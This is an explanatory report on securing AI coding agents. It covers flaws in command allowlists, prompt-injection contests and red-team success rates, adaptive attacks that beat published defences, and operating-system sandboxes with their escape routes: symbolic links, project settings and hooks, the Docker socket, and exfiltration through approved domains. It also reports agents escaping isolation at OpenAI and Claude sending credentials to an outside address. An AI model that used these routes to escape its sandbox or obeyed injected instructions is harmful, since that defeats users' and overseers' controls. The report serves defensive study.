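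Anthropic's guide to the Bash tool recommends an allowlist over a blocklist, because a blocklist misses any command its author did not anticipate. The guide's sample check permits nine programs and rejects the symbols that join commands, but only when spaces separate those symbols from the words around them. Anthropic points out this gap and calls the check "a tripwire for obvious mistakes, not an enforcement boundary". The check would also allow one of the nine programs, a search tool, to run with its option to delete files. The guide identifies isolation as the real control and recommends running the whole session in a container or a virtual machine.

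### Eight agents in one study

It is unclear from the advisories for Cursor and Claude Code whether the two companies had been unusually careless or their products had merely attracted the most scrutiny. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) at the South Korean university KAIST studied eight widely used coding agents. They intercepted the messages between each agent and its model and examined the code where they could. They assumed that an attacker controlled either files in the project or content that the agent fetched from elsewhere.

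Lee and colleagues found 15 security issues. By combining them, they could run any command in five of the eight agents and steal data from anywhere on the machine in four, all without the user's approval. All five agents were vulnerable in their default settings. They attributed the issues to weak policies, such as letting an agent reach files outside the project, and to programming mistakes.

The total of 15 leaves out some reports that the companies regarded as intended behaviour. Two of the 15 had received CVE numbers and fixes when the researchers wrote their paper. The companies mainly objected that the user starts the attack, for instance by asking the agent to read a malicious web page. Lee and colleagues replied that searching the web and copying a project from the internet are normal parts of a programmer's work.

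### Five advisories in October 2026

Flaws of this kind continued to appear. Between 13 and 16 October 2026, five advisories came out for four coding agents and a toolkit for building agents. Cornelißen (2026) collected them in *Coding-Agenten* and saw the same pattern in each, with the software checking something other than what finally runs.

Two of the advisories concern command allowlists. The coding agent Mistral Vibe used a parser to break commands into parts before classifying them. An attacker could hide a command as ordinary text in a variable and have Bash unpack it later. The parser detected only the permitted command at the end of the line. Mistral fixed this in version 2.25.4, released on 12 September, a month before the advisory.

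Roo Code removed redirections, which send a command's output somewhere else, before comparing the command with the user's list. Its pattern for this removed too much, so the program name it checked could differ from the one Bash ran. The flaw matters only if the user has turned on automatic approval. It affects every version. Roo Code's developers archived the project in May 2026, so no fix will come. The extension can still be installed and still works, so Cornelißen advised its users to switch to a maintained agent.

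Two more advisories involve the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. A project can include a settings file that lists MCP servers, the programs that provide these tools. Some of these servers run on the user's computer, so the file may in effect contain commands to run.

JetBrains's Junie CLI could run code from such a file in an untrusted project until version 26.8.3. JetBrains gave no further details. ZCode, an agent from the Chinese company Z.ai, connected to every server on a project's list as soon as the user opened the project. The advisory covers version 3.11.2.6792 and does not show whether newer versions have a fix. Cornelißen advises against opening other people's projects in ZCode.

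These two cases fit the pattern less well than the allowlist flaws because, as Cornelißen acknowledges, there was no approval step to bypass. A better parser would not have helped, since the agent treated the user's decision to open a folder as permission to start whatever programs the folder specified.

The fifth advisory concerns the Claude Agent SDK for Python, a toolkit that developers use to build agents on Claude Code. To resume an earlier session, an application gives the toolkit the session's identifier. The toolkit passed the identifier to Claude Code's command-line program without checking it, and the program treated a suitably written identifier as an option. An attacker could use that option to start a program of their choice outside the toolkit's permission system.

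Only applications that accepted session identifiers from outsiders, for example in a web address, were vulnerable. The identifier was not a command, so checking commands against a permitted list would not have caught it. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 0.2.121 on 17 July, three months before the advisory.

Claude Code asks for approval before it uses MCP servers listed in a project, but only in interactive sessions. In automated runs and in sessions that a developer starts through the Agent SDK, there is nobody to ask, and Claude Code loads the servers without approval.

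## 2024 to 2026: competitions and red-team tests of filters and agents

Competitions and red-team tests, in which people attack a system with permission, can produce an attack success rate because the organisers record failed attempts too. A security advisory describes a flaw, but not how many people looked for one and failed. A defence that stops nearly every attempt can still be bypassed eventually, so a low rate does not prove that it is secure.

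### Capture the flag

Many of these tests use a format from computer security called capture the flag, in which the defender protects a secret, the flag, and attackers try to obtain it. In tests of agents, the flag can instead be a forbidden action, such as a payment to a particular account. A program can check whether the attacker submitted the right string or the agent called the payment tool with that account number, so nobody has to decide whether a reply was harmful enough to count.

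Organisers also have to check that the defended system still works, because a chatbot that refuses every request will never reveal a secret. A captured flag proves that the defence can fail, but an uncaptured flag is weaker evidence that the defence is secure, because the result depends on who attacked, for how long and what they knew about the defence.

### Filters for a six-character secret

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at SaTML, an academic conference on secure machine learning. Each defending team had to stop a chatbot from revealing a six-character secret in its instructions, which is about the easiest job a filter could have. Teams could write further instructions for the model, a Python program that altered or blocked its replies, and a prompt for a second model that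 edited them. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, both now long out of date.

Teams submitted 72 defences, and the organisers accepted the 44 that left the chatbot useful for ordinary questions. Attackers could then practise on each defence as much as they liked, with random secrets in place of the real one. In the scored round they had ten guesses per defence and lost points for every conversation they used.

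Attackers broke all 44 defences at least once. About 4% of the 137,063 recorded conversations succeeded, an average of more than 120 successes per defence.

The filters typically searched replies for the secret and simple variations on it, such as different capitalization. Attackers got the secret out in forms the defenders had not anticipated. Cursor's denylist failed for much the same reason a year later. The SaTML defenders, however, had the advantage of knowing exactly which string to block. A filter meant to stop a chatbot from revealing other customers' data would have no such string to search for.

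Some filters helped attackers, because a chatbot might reply differently when its output contained the real secret. An attacker could then confirm the secret without using up one of the ten guesses. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that developers should assess a filter as part of the whole system, because its behaviour can reveal how the defence works.

The three winning defence teams all put decoy secrets in the chatbot's instructions. The decoys slowed attackers down, but they never changed, so a patient attacker could learn to recognise them. The winners made little use of the second model. One team only let it restore capital letters, because it made unwanted edits when given more complicated instructions, and another team left it out. Two of the three teams also won prizes for their attacks. Attackers often guessed correctly that other teams had built defences like their own.

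### Agents with tools

The SaTML chatbots could only leak text. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan held a much larger contest against agents with tools. The UK AI Security Institute was a sponsor. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for prizes totalling $171,800 and made about 1.8 million attempted attacks on agents built on 22 models.

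Each of the 44 scenarios gave the agent a job, some simulated tools and a set of rules. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients, and the attacker had to obtain the records of someone other than the current user. Checking whether an attack had succeeded was more complicated than at SaTML. An AI system gave the first verdict, and contestants could appeal to human experts.

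Contestants could talk to the agent directly or hide instructions in data that it would read. Direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and hidden instructions 27.1%. When the goal was a forbidden action, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. This is a problem for coding agents, which spend much of their time reading files that other people wrote.

These percentages are per user session. Dividing the roughly 62,000 successes by all 1.8 million attempts gives only 3.4%, presumably because a session could include several attempts. Most attacks failed by either measure, but contestants broke every model in every type of scenario where they attacked it.

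Gray Swan then selected 4,700 successful attacks for a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming (ART) and replayed them against 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. With ten, most models broke their rules in nearly every scenario. More capable models were not reliably safer. For example, GPT-4.5 was much larger and more capable than GPT-4o, but not correspondingly harder to attack.

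Gray Swan's later contest included coding agents and newer models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time on coding agents and 4.8% of the time on agents using other kinds of tools. The coding scenarios came from real transcripts, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that these may resemble the examples developers use in safety training.

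The contest's rules lowered the success rates in one way and raised them in another. An attack usually counted only if the agent did something harmful and its final message to the user showed no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate, but often revealed the attack. Contestants' knowledge raised the rates, because they could read the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they needed, while a real attacker would usually have to guess both.

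The results behind Opus 4.5's 0.5% rate were also uneven. Contestants succeeded against it at least once in 13 of the 37 main scenarios and never in the other 24.

### Twelve published defences

Developers often tested a new defence by replaying a fixed collection of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argued that such tests are misleading because a real attacker can study the defence and change the attack. They tested 12 published defences, some meant to stop prompt injection and others meant to stop users from getting harmful answers from a model. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

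Nasr and colleagues tested most of the defences with a program that proposed an attack, scored the result, kept the most promising versions and tried again. More than 90% of these adaptive attacks succeeded against most of the defences. The following results are for agents in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office and banking tasks.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
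|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses special markers to separate instructions from outside text | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Each uses a separate model to detect suspicious text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Also uses a separate detector | 71% |
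| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request, and looks for tool calls that still occur | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

With AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the success rate against the first two had been as low as 1%, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%. Those tests measured resistance to attacks already in circulation when the developers built the defences.

A better list of attacks would not fix the detectors, because many successful injections looked like ordinary office instructions, such as a company rule about record-keeping. A detector strict enough to flag them would also flag a lot of harmless text. Nasr and colleagues still thought detectors were worth having because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

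The program had plenty of computing power and, when attacking a detector, could see the detector's confidence. Few real attackers would have that information, so the test was arguably too generous to the attacker. Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 people, who got much less feedback but still beat all 40 challenges. On a selected subset, the program succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants, taken together, 100%. The contestants could watch the agent's actions. Someone attacking a stranger's computer can't do that, but can install the same product and practise on it first.

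The results cannot be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best on each one. This kind of test also cannot prove that a defence is secure, so a developer can report at most that capable people tried hard to break it and failed.

### One attempt and a hundred

Newer models have done much better on ART, the benchmark on which Anthropic reported attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.7 of about 0.1% for one attempt and 5–6% for 100. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 100, this is about 9.5%, which is higher than the reported 5–6%.

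The measured figure is lower, but that alone doesn't show that the attempts are dependent, because Anthropic rounded the single-attempt rate. A true rate of 0.05% would give about 5% after 100 independent attempts.

The figures are clearer for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and over 99% with 100.

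The likely explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an agent always resists in 40 scenarios out of 100 and is fairly weak in the other 60. With repeated attempts, attackers' success rate would rise quickly, then level off near 60%. A user therefore can't learn much from an average about their own agent, which could be used in either kind of scenario.

The single-attempt success rate matters more when an attacker can reach many agents at once. If 10,000 agents each read one hostile web page, and such attacks succeed 0.1% of the time, on average ten agents will follow the attacker's instructions, and the attacker won't need to try any of them twice.

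The fall from 63% to 5–6% is only a rough measure of progress, because Gray Swan may have used different attacks on the two models. Developers also train their models on attacks like these. Gray Swan gave the data from its later contest to the companies whose models it tested, and the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists Gray Swan's prompt injection scenarios among the training material for Beam, an open model. This training is useful, but it makes a low score on familiar attacks a weaker indication of how a model will handle new ones.

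### Claude Code and Codex, July 2026

Most of these tests used simulated agents. In July 2026, the company Trajectory Labs tested two real products, Claude Code and Codex, in the versions then available. Anthropic commissioned the test and published the results in August in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Trajectory Labs ran each of the test's 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times and withheld the scenarios from Anthropic. It tested each product with and without that product's automated reviewer. An attack succeeded if it would have led the agent to do something irreversible and harmful, such as sending out private data or committing fraud.

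| Product and mode | Automated reviewer | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Yes | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Claude Code, bypass permissions | No | Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, Auto-review | Yes | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access | No | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

In Codex, the reviewer cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds. The percentages correspond to 137 successes in 720 attempts without it and 42 with it. The results provide almost no evidence about Claude Code's reviewer, because so few attacks got past the models themselves. If the average of 0.09% covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, and a fall from two to zero could easily be chance.

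The true success rate may be above zero even if no attempt succeeds. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly set the upper limit at the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is roughly 3/n. With 720 independent attempts, the limit is about 0.4%.

But ten runs of the same scenario provide less evidence than single runs of ten different scenarios. If each attack almost always works on a model or almost always fails, the last nine runs add very little to the first. The effective sample size is then 72, the number of scenarios, and the limit rises to about 4%. The right limit for Claude Code is probably somewhere between the two. Even the higher limit is below the 5.83% measured for Codex with its reviewer, although that measurement has its own margin of error.

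Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs tuned its attacks against Opus 4.7, an older model outside the comparison, and did not adapt them to the models it tested. This made every model a new target for the attacks, but it left out the persistent attacker whom Nasr and colleagues consider the real test.

It is hard to tell which company this favoured. Zou and colleagues found that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses, which would have put Claude at a disadvantage. But Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that broke the most resistant Claude model also worked well on other companies' models.

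Trajectory Labs connected both products to a web browser with the same in-house software, so the test did not cover safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning setting and the Claude models at a high one. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledged that the update could change them.

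Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the test at least put competing products through the same scenarios. The figures that developers publish separately often can't be compared. VentureBeat gives the example of OpenAI's robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's 31.5% success rate for attacks on an agent using a web browser. OpenAI's score was for known attacks on one part of its system, and higher was better. Anthropic's rate was for an attacker that adapted its attacks across 129 browser environments, and lower was better.

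In a public challenge in June 2026, people made 6,000 attempts to hack an AI assistant, and all of them failed. The 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the success rate at 0.05%, but only for attempts like those 6,000. Willison (2026) took the result as a sign that training models against prompt injection was making attacks much harder. He still advised against using an agent where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage, since somebody with a more sophisticated method might succeed.

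### When the attacker is also an AI

By autumn 2026, human contestants were running out of attacks that worked on the best models. Some recent Gemini and Claude models were vulnerable to less than 1% of the attacks Gray Swan had collected in its contests. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this meant prompt injection was nearly solved. It used a group of AI agents that searched for attacks together, with up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios.

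Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant model tested. Attackers succeeded against it in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% by the end. They succeeded in 90% to 99% of scenarios against the three other Gemini models, and in 99% against three leading open models.

The success of the attacks depended heavily on the strength of the attacker. When Kurakin and colleagues used any of three weaker Gemini models as the attacker, Argon resisted in every scenario for the first 150 attempts. Only attackers running on Argon itself got through in that comparison. A tester using only the weaker attackers could reasonably have reported a success rate of zero, but that result would not have held once someone tried a stronger attacker.

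With repeated attempts, Argon's results also changed in the opposite way from Opus 4.5's. If the later attempts had been only as effective as the first 150, the attackers would have succeeded in about 26% of scenarios by the end, instead of 34%. With only 100 scenarios, part of the difference may be chance, but attackers that learn as they go would also produce this pattern. A short test can therefore underestimate the risk from a long attack.

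These figures don't estimate how often someone could steal data through a Google product, because Kurakin and colleagues turned off the defences that Google places around its models. They also counted any specified tool call unrelated to the user's task, such as recording somebody's health data during a request to book a tutor. A model has less reason to refuse a harmless action like this than an obvious theft. They chose such goals to test whether a model sticks to its user's instructions rather than whether it can recognise a crime, and pointed out that a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to an attack.

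In a smaller trial, Kurakin and colleagues left Google's defences on and tested Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of the weaker models in the main test, on a standard set of 80 scenarios with harmful goals. Their attackers, this time running on an open model, succeeded in six scenarios within 25 attempts each. An existing public attack tool succeeded in two. The researchers concluded that developers should not rely on training the model alone and should add other layers of defence.

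Testers also need containment that works. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that agents under evaluation at OpenAI had escaped their supposed isolation in July.

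## October 2025 onward: sandboxes enforced by the operating system

By the time of that escape, ordinary coding agents had sandboxes too. Anthropic added one to Claude Code in October 2025, and by July 2026 Cursor, Codex and Google's coding agents also had them. In a sandbox, the operating system blocks access to forbidden files and connections while a command runs, so the harness doesn't have to predict what the command will do, as it does with a command filter.

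### How the operating system enforces the limits

To open a file, a program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel normally checks whether the user has permission to open that file. If the program is sandboxed, the kernel also checks the request against a further set of limits. If the request falls outside them, the kernel blocks it and returns an error.

Suppose Ana's agent is working on her web shop, and a hidden instruction tells it to overwrite the salaries file in the neighbouring folder. The agent could encode the command or write it into a script, as Backslash's researchers did to get past Cursor's denylist. Neither method gets past the sandbox, because however the command is written, some program has to open the salaries file for writing through the kernel, and the kernel blocks it.

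Any program the command starts inherits the same limits. *Beyond permission prompts*, Anthropic's post introducing the sandbox, lists scripts and subprocesses among the things the sandbox covers. When an agent runs a project's tests, for instance, the kernel checks every request the test code makes.

By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read most of the computer but write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, according to Anthropic's documentation. So unless Ana had put that folder off limits, the agent could read the salaries file but not change it. Anthropic probably left reading so open because programs need libraries and settings from many parts of a computer.

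The operating system blocks sandboxed commands from reaching the internet except through a proxy, a program that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the name of the requested site against an allowlist and connects if the site is on it. If the site is new, Claude Code normally asks the user. Commands can't edit the allowlist because the proxy is outside the sandbox.

### Why an agent needs both limits

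File limits and network limits each have a serious gap that the other one covers.

| File limits | Network limits | What a hostile command could do |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Read, change or send out anything the user can |
| On | Off | Send out any file it can read, and download more software |
| Off | On | Change files that run later with wider access, and so escape the network limits too |
| On | On | Damage the project, or misuse a site on the allowlist |

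With file limits but no network limits, the agent could read the user's private keys and send them to an attacker. Claude Code relies heavily on network limits to prevent this because its default settings let commands read so many files.

If a sandbox restricts network access but lets the agent write anywhere, the agent could still escape. It could add a line to the start-up file in the user's home folder, which the shell runs every time the user opens a command line. That line would later run outside the sandbox, with full network access. The agent could also change Claude Code's own settings to give itself more freedom next time.

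Since version 2.1.216, Claude Code has let users turn off the file limits and keep the network limits. Anthropic recommends this only when the user trusts the work not to widen its own access. A project's settings can't turn off the file limits, because a downloaded project could then remove the user's protection against it.

### Seatbelt, bubblewrap, gVisor and virtual machines

Anthropic uses four isolation mechanisms across its products. They differ mainly in how much the agent's programs share with the computer underneath.

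| Mechanism | Where Anthropic uses it | What separates the agent's programs from the computer | Files they can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt | Claude Code on Macs | The Mac's kernel applies a set of rules to each program | The project and any folders the user has added |
| bubblewrap | Claude Code on Linux | The Linux kernel gives each program a restricted view of the files and network | The project and any folders the user has added |
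| gVisor container | Code that Claude runs for users of the claude.ai website | A substitute kernel handles most requests before they reach the server's own kernel | Temporary files from one session |
| Virtual machine | Claude Cowork, a desktop product for general office work | A separate operating system, with its own kernel, runs on simulated hardware | The folder the user has selected |

Seatbelt comes with every Mac, but Linux users have to install bubblewrap. The sandbox also blocks the network differently on each system. According to *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime*, a third-party guide to the open-source code behind the sandbox, the Mac version writes Seatbelt rules for each case and connects programs to the proxy through local ports. The Linux version puts the program in a separate network and connects it to the proxy through a Unix socket, a channel between programs on the same machine.

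Both start quickly because the agent's programs still run on the user's own kernel, but a flaw in that kernel could let a program escape. gVisor reduces this risk by letting programs make far fewer direct requests to the kernel. A virtual machine reduces it by giving programs a different kernel, but takes the longest to start.

The two stronger mechanisms make it easier to keep files private. The only folders from the user's computer that appear in Cowork's virtual machine are the selected folder and Claude's settings folder. Passwords stay in the computer's own password store. The salaries file isn't in the virtual machine, so no rule has to block it. Users can also make the selected folder read-only, or let the agent change files but not delete them.

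Anthropic chose between the mechanisms partly based on who would use each product. Programmers can usually read a shell command and decide whether to allow an exception to the sandbox. Most office workers can't, so Cowork needed a boundary that didn't depend on their judgement.

In the first version of Cowork, the agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside could grant it an exception. This was the strictest of Anthropic's desktop designs, but when the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and Claude could not help the user find the fault. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside the virtual machine, so that only the code the agent runs stays inside. Anthropic considers the reduction in security small because the virtual machine still limits that code.

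Anthropic also moved local MCP servers outside the sandbox, because some need to work with other programs on the computer. The servers now have the same access as the user's other software, so anyone who installs one has to trust it.

Isolation also creates a problem for companies, because the security software that monitors their employees' computers for suspicious activity can't inspect what happens inside a virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs of Cowork's activity afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

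### Fewer prompts, with exceptions

In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%, because commands can run without approval when the operating system already limits what they can do.

The figure measures interruptions, not how many attacks the sandbox would stop. Interruptions matter for security indirectly, because people who see many prompts stop reading them. The figure also comes from Anthropic's own staff, whose work may need fewer exceptions than other people's.

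In late 2026, the sandbox was still off by default, and it covered only shell commands. Claude Code's tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow its permission rules instead. If Ana blocked the salaries folder in the sandbox settings alone, a shell command couldn't read it, but the file-reading tool might. Hooks, which are commands Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments, and MCP servers on her computer have all the access she has. Anthropic recommends running Claude Code itself in a container or virtual machine to put everything behind one boundary.

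Claude Code also runs commands without a sandbox on Windows, unless the user runs it inside WSL2, a Linux system within Windows. If the sandbox can't start on any computer, perhaps because a required program is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands anyway. An administrator can make it stop instead. A user who turned the sandbox on and then moved to a new computer could miss the warning and not realize the protection was gone.

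The sandbox also has a deliberate way out. Some programs don't work inside it, so when a command fails, Claude may retry it outside. In the default mode, the user has to approve the retry. But if the user has already written an allow rule for the command, perhaps only to avoid routine prompts, the rule approves the retry too, and no prompt appears. Users can turn off these retries, and since version 2.1.285 a project's settings can't turn them back on.

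Users can also list commands that should always run outside the sandbox. Claude Code compares this list with the text of each command, which is the same weak method that denylists use. Here a missed match is fairly safe, because a command with an unusual spelling stays in the sandbox. An entry that permits too much is more dangerous. If Docker is on the list, for example, an agent could edit a project file that Docker takes instructions from, then have Docker follow them outside the sandbox.

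### The exercise of February 2026

Limits on an agent's environment are most clearly useful when a harmful action appears to be what the user wants. In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, an employee ran a prompt from a deceptive email, and Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs.

Anthropic thought a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. It concluded that only the environment could have stopped the theft, either by keeping the credentials out of reach or by blocking the outgoing message.

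Claude Code's default sandbox settings might not have been enough. Commands could probably still have read the credentials, so protection would have depended on the network limits. In an interactive session, Claude Code would have asked the employee whether to allow the new outside address, and someone who had already trusted the email could easily have said yes. An organisation can close this gap by fixing the list of permitted sites in advance, so that Claude Code refuses any other site without asking.

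Anthropic's staff then shared the prompt on Slack to discuss it, until someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. The staff added distinctive text to the conversation so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### Settings that took effect too early

A sandbox also depends on what happens before it starts. When a user opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether to trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of ways a project could run code before the user answered.

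In the simplest case, the project included a settings file with a hook. Claude Code read the settings and ran the hook at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the project. A programmer could have triggered the hook just by opening a colleague's proposed changes for review. Anthropic fixed all three cases by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading or running anything from the project.

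A flaw also let malicious projects bypass the trust question. Git allows one project to have several working folders, each with a small file that points to shared data. Claude Code used this file to decide whether the user had already trusted the project, but did not check that the file was accurate. According to GCVE's *Claude Code*, a list of known flaws in the product, a malicious project could use the file to point to a folder that the user had trusted before. Claude Code would then run the project's hooks without asking. The attacker had to know or guess the name of such a folder. The flaw appeared in version 2.1.63, and Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.84.

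Before version 2.1.75, Claude Code also loaded settings for a whole Windows computer from a folder that any user could create, without checking who owned it. One user of a shared computer could therefore impose settings on everyone else. As with the project settings, Claude Code applied these because of where they were stored, without verifying that the location could be trusted.

### Data sent through an approved address

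An allowlist of websites has the same weakness as an allowlist of commands, because a permitted site can be used for more than the person who permitted it intended. Cowork can't work without Anthropic's servers, so its allowlist included their address, but those servers also accept file uploads from any customer.

An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could exploit this. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, reading other files in the folder and uploading them to that account. Every part of the sandbox worked as designed, and the proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

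Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations, but it now treats each entry as permission to use everything available at that address. To fix the problem, it added another proxy inside the virtual machine, which forwards a request to Anthropic's servers only if the request carries the temporary key issued to that machine. The servers couldn't make this check because a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer.

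Claude Code on the web, which runs sessions in Anthropic's cloud, has had a more specific check since its launch in October 2025. When the agent sends changes to a GitHub project, a proxy checks that they are going to the permitted branch (line of development) and then adds the user's real access token, which works like a password. The agent can't steal the token because it never has it. This protects one service well, but someone has to write a similar check for each service the agent uses.

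Keeping keys outside the sandbox also moves the risk to whatever hands them out. Docker promised that developers' keys would never enter the sandbox in Docker Sandboxes, its product for running coding agents. On 30 November 2026, Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* described how an attacker could still get the keys through an "agent kit", a packaged configuration from a third party. After a developer approved a harmless kit, Docker applied that approval to later versions, so an update could direct the developer's real keys to the attacker. Docker fixed this in version 0.55.0.

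Claude Code's built-in proxy accepts the site name that a program gives and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic acknowledged early on that a program might therefore reach a different site from the one it named, and that allowing a broad domain such as GitHub could let data leak. Organisations that need stricter checks can supply their own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic, but that proxy needs careful protection because it can read everything the agent sends, including passwords.

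According to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, an early version of Anthropic's runtime did not properly enforce network limits if the user had approved no sites. Someone who left the list of approved sites empty to block everything could have had a sandbox that blocked too little. Version 0.0.16 fixed the fault.

In October 2026, the security start-up AIR reported a harder case in Vercel Sandbox, a cloud service that runs code for agents. Smalley (2026) explained in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that an approved server could be made to pass data on to an attacker. Servers check digital certificates, which computers use to prove their identity, and a specially made certificate could cause the approved server to contact the attacker's server. The sandbox itself contacted only approved servers, so its network filter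 had nothing to block.

Vercel told AIR that it needed time to find a fix, and none was available when Smalley's article appeared on 13 October. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, but couldn't rule it out. Blocking more sites would not help, because the leak goes through a permitted one. Vercel's customers could lower the risk by approving fewer servers and keeping valuable secrets out of the sandbox.

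### A link that crossed the boundary

A command in Claude Code's sandbox couldn't write outside the project, but before version 2.1.64 it could create a symbolic link that pointed there. Claude Code's own file tools ran outside the sandbox, so if one of them later wrote to a path that went through the link, it changed a file elsewhere on the computer without asking the user.

NIST's *CVE-2026-39861 Detail* notes that neither the sandboxed command nor Claude Code could have done this alone. The sandbox stopped the command from writing outside it, and Claude Code was supposed to ask before doing so. An attacker had to combine the two and use a prompt injection to make the agent take the necessary steps. The advisory rates the flaw 7.7 out of 10 because a write to the right file could lead to code running outside the sandbox.

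The folder checks of 2025 also mishandled links, but in those cases a single program misjudged a path. Here, a program with few permissions set up a path that a more privileged program then used. Testing the sandbox alone would have found nothing wrong, and testing the file tools on a normal project might also have missed the problem.

### Files that other programs run later

An agent has to change files in its project. Other programs on the computer read those files, and some run the code they find there. A code editor, for example, may start tasks listed in a project file or run the project's copy of Python. These programs usually run outside the agent's sandbox, with the user's full permissions.

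*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reported seven flaws in Cursor, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Cohen and his co-authors work at Pillar Security, which sells software for monitoring agents. In most of the cases, the agent stayed inside its sandbox and wrote a file it was allowed to write, and then something outside the sandbox acted on the file.

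| Failure mode | Product | Cause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sandbox built as a denylist | Antigravity | The Seatbelt rules allowed whatever their authors had not blocked | Google judged it hard to exploit |
| Project settings that act as code | Cursor | A Python extension ran a program file that the agent could change | Fixed |
| Project settings that act as code | Cursor | Path rules overlooked Git data stored under an unusual name | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
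| Project settings that act as code | Cursor | Hooks in the project ran outside the sandbox | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Project settings that act as code | Antigravity | The editor ran a task file that the agent had written | Google judged it hard to exploit |
| Safe commands recognised by name | Codex | A Git command on the safe list could do more than read | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Local services outside the sandbox | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Sandboxed agents could reach Docker's background service | Fixed |

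Two of the failure modes have the same problems as command lists. Antigravity used Seatbelt, which can enforce a strict policy, but Antigravity's rules allowed everything by default and blocked particular operations. Codex approved a Git command by its name, although Git's options and settings can make the same command start other programs. OpenAI paid a reward for the report and treated the flaw as high severity.

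A sandbox that strictly limits access to files can also fail if the agent can reach a powerful service outside it, such as Docker's background service. Docker needs wide powers over a computer to set up containers, and it takes requests from other programs through a Unix socket. An agent that can reach the socket can use Docker to do things the sandbox forbids. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code had warned since the early days of its sandbox that access to this socket amounted to access to the whole computer.

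The four flaws in project settings are harder to rule out in general. Editors and version-control tools run commands from project settings to save programmers time. Most of these features are older than coding agents, so their designers could assume that a person had written the settings, or at least looked at them. Cursor's sandbox confined the agent to the project, but programs outside the sandbox took instructions from files in the project.

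The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that Google did not patch the two Antigravity flaws. Google accepted them as valid but lowered their severity because an attacker would have to trick the developer or get them to trust a project containing hidden instructions.

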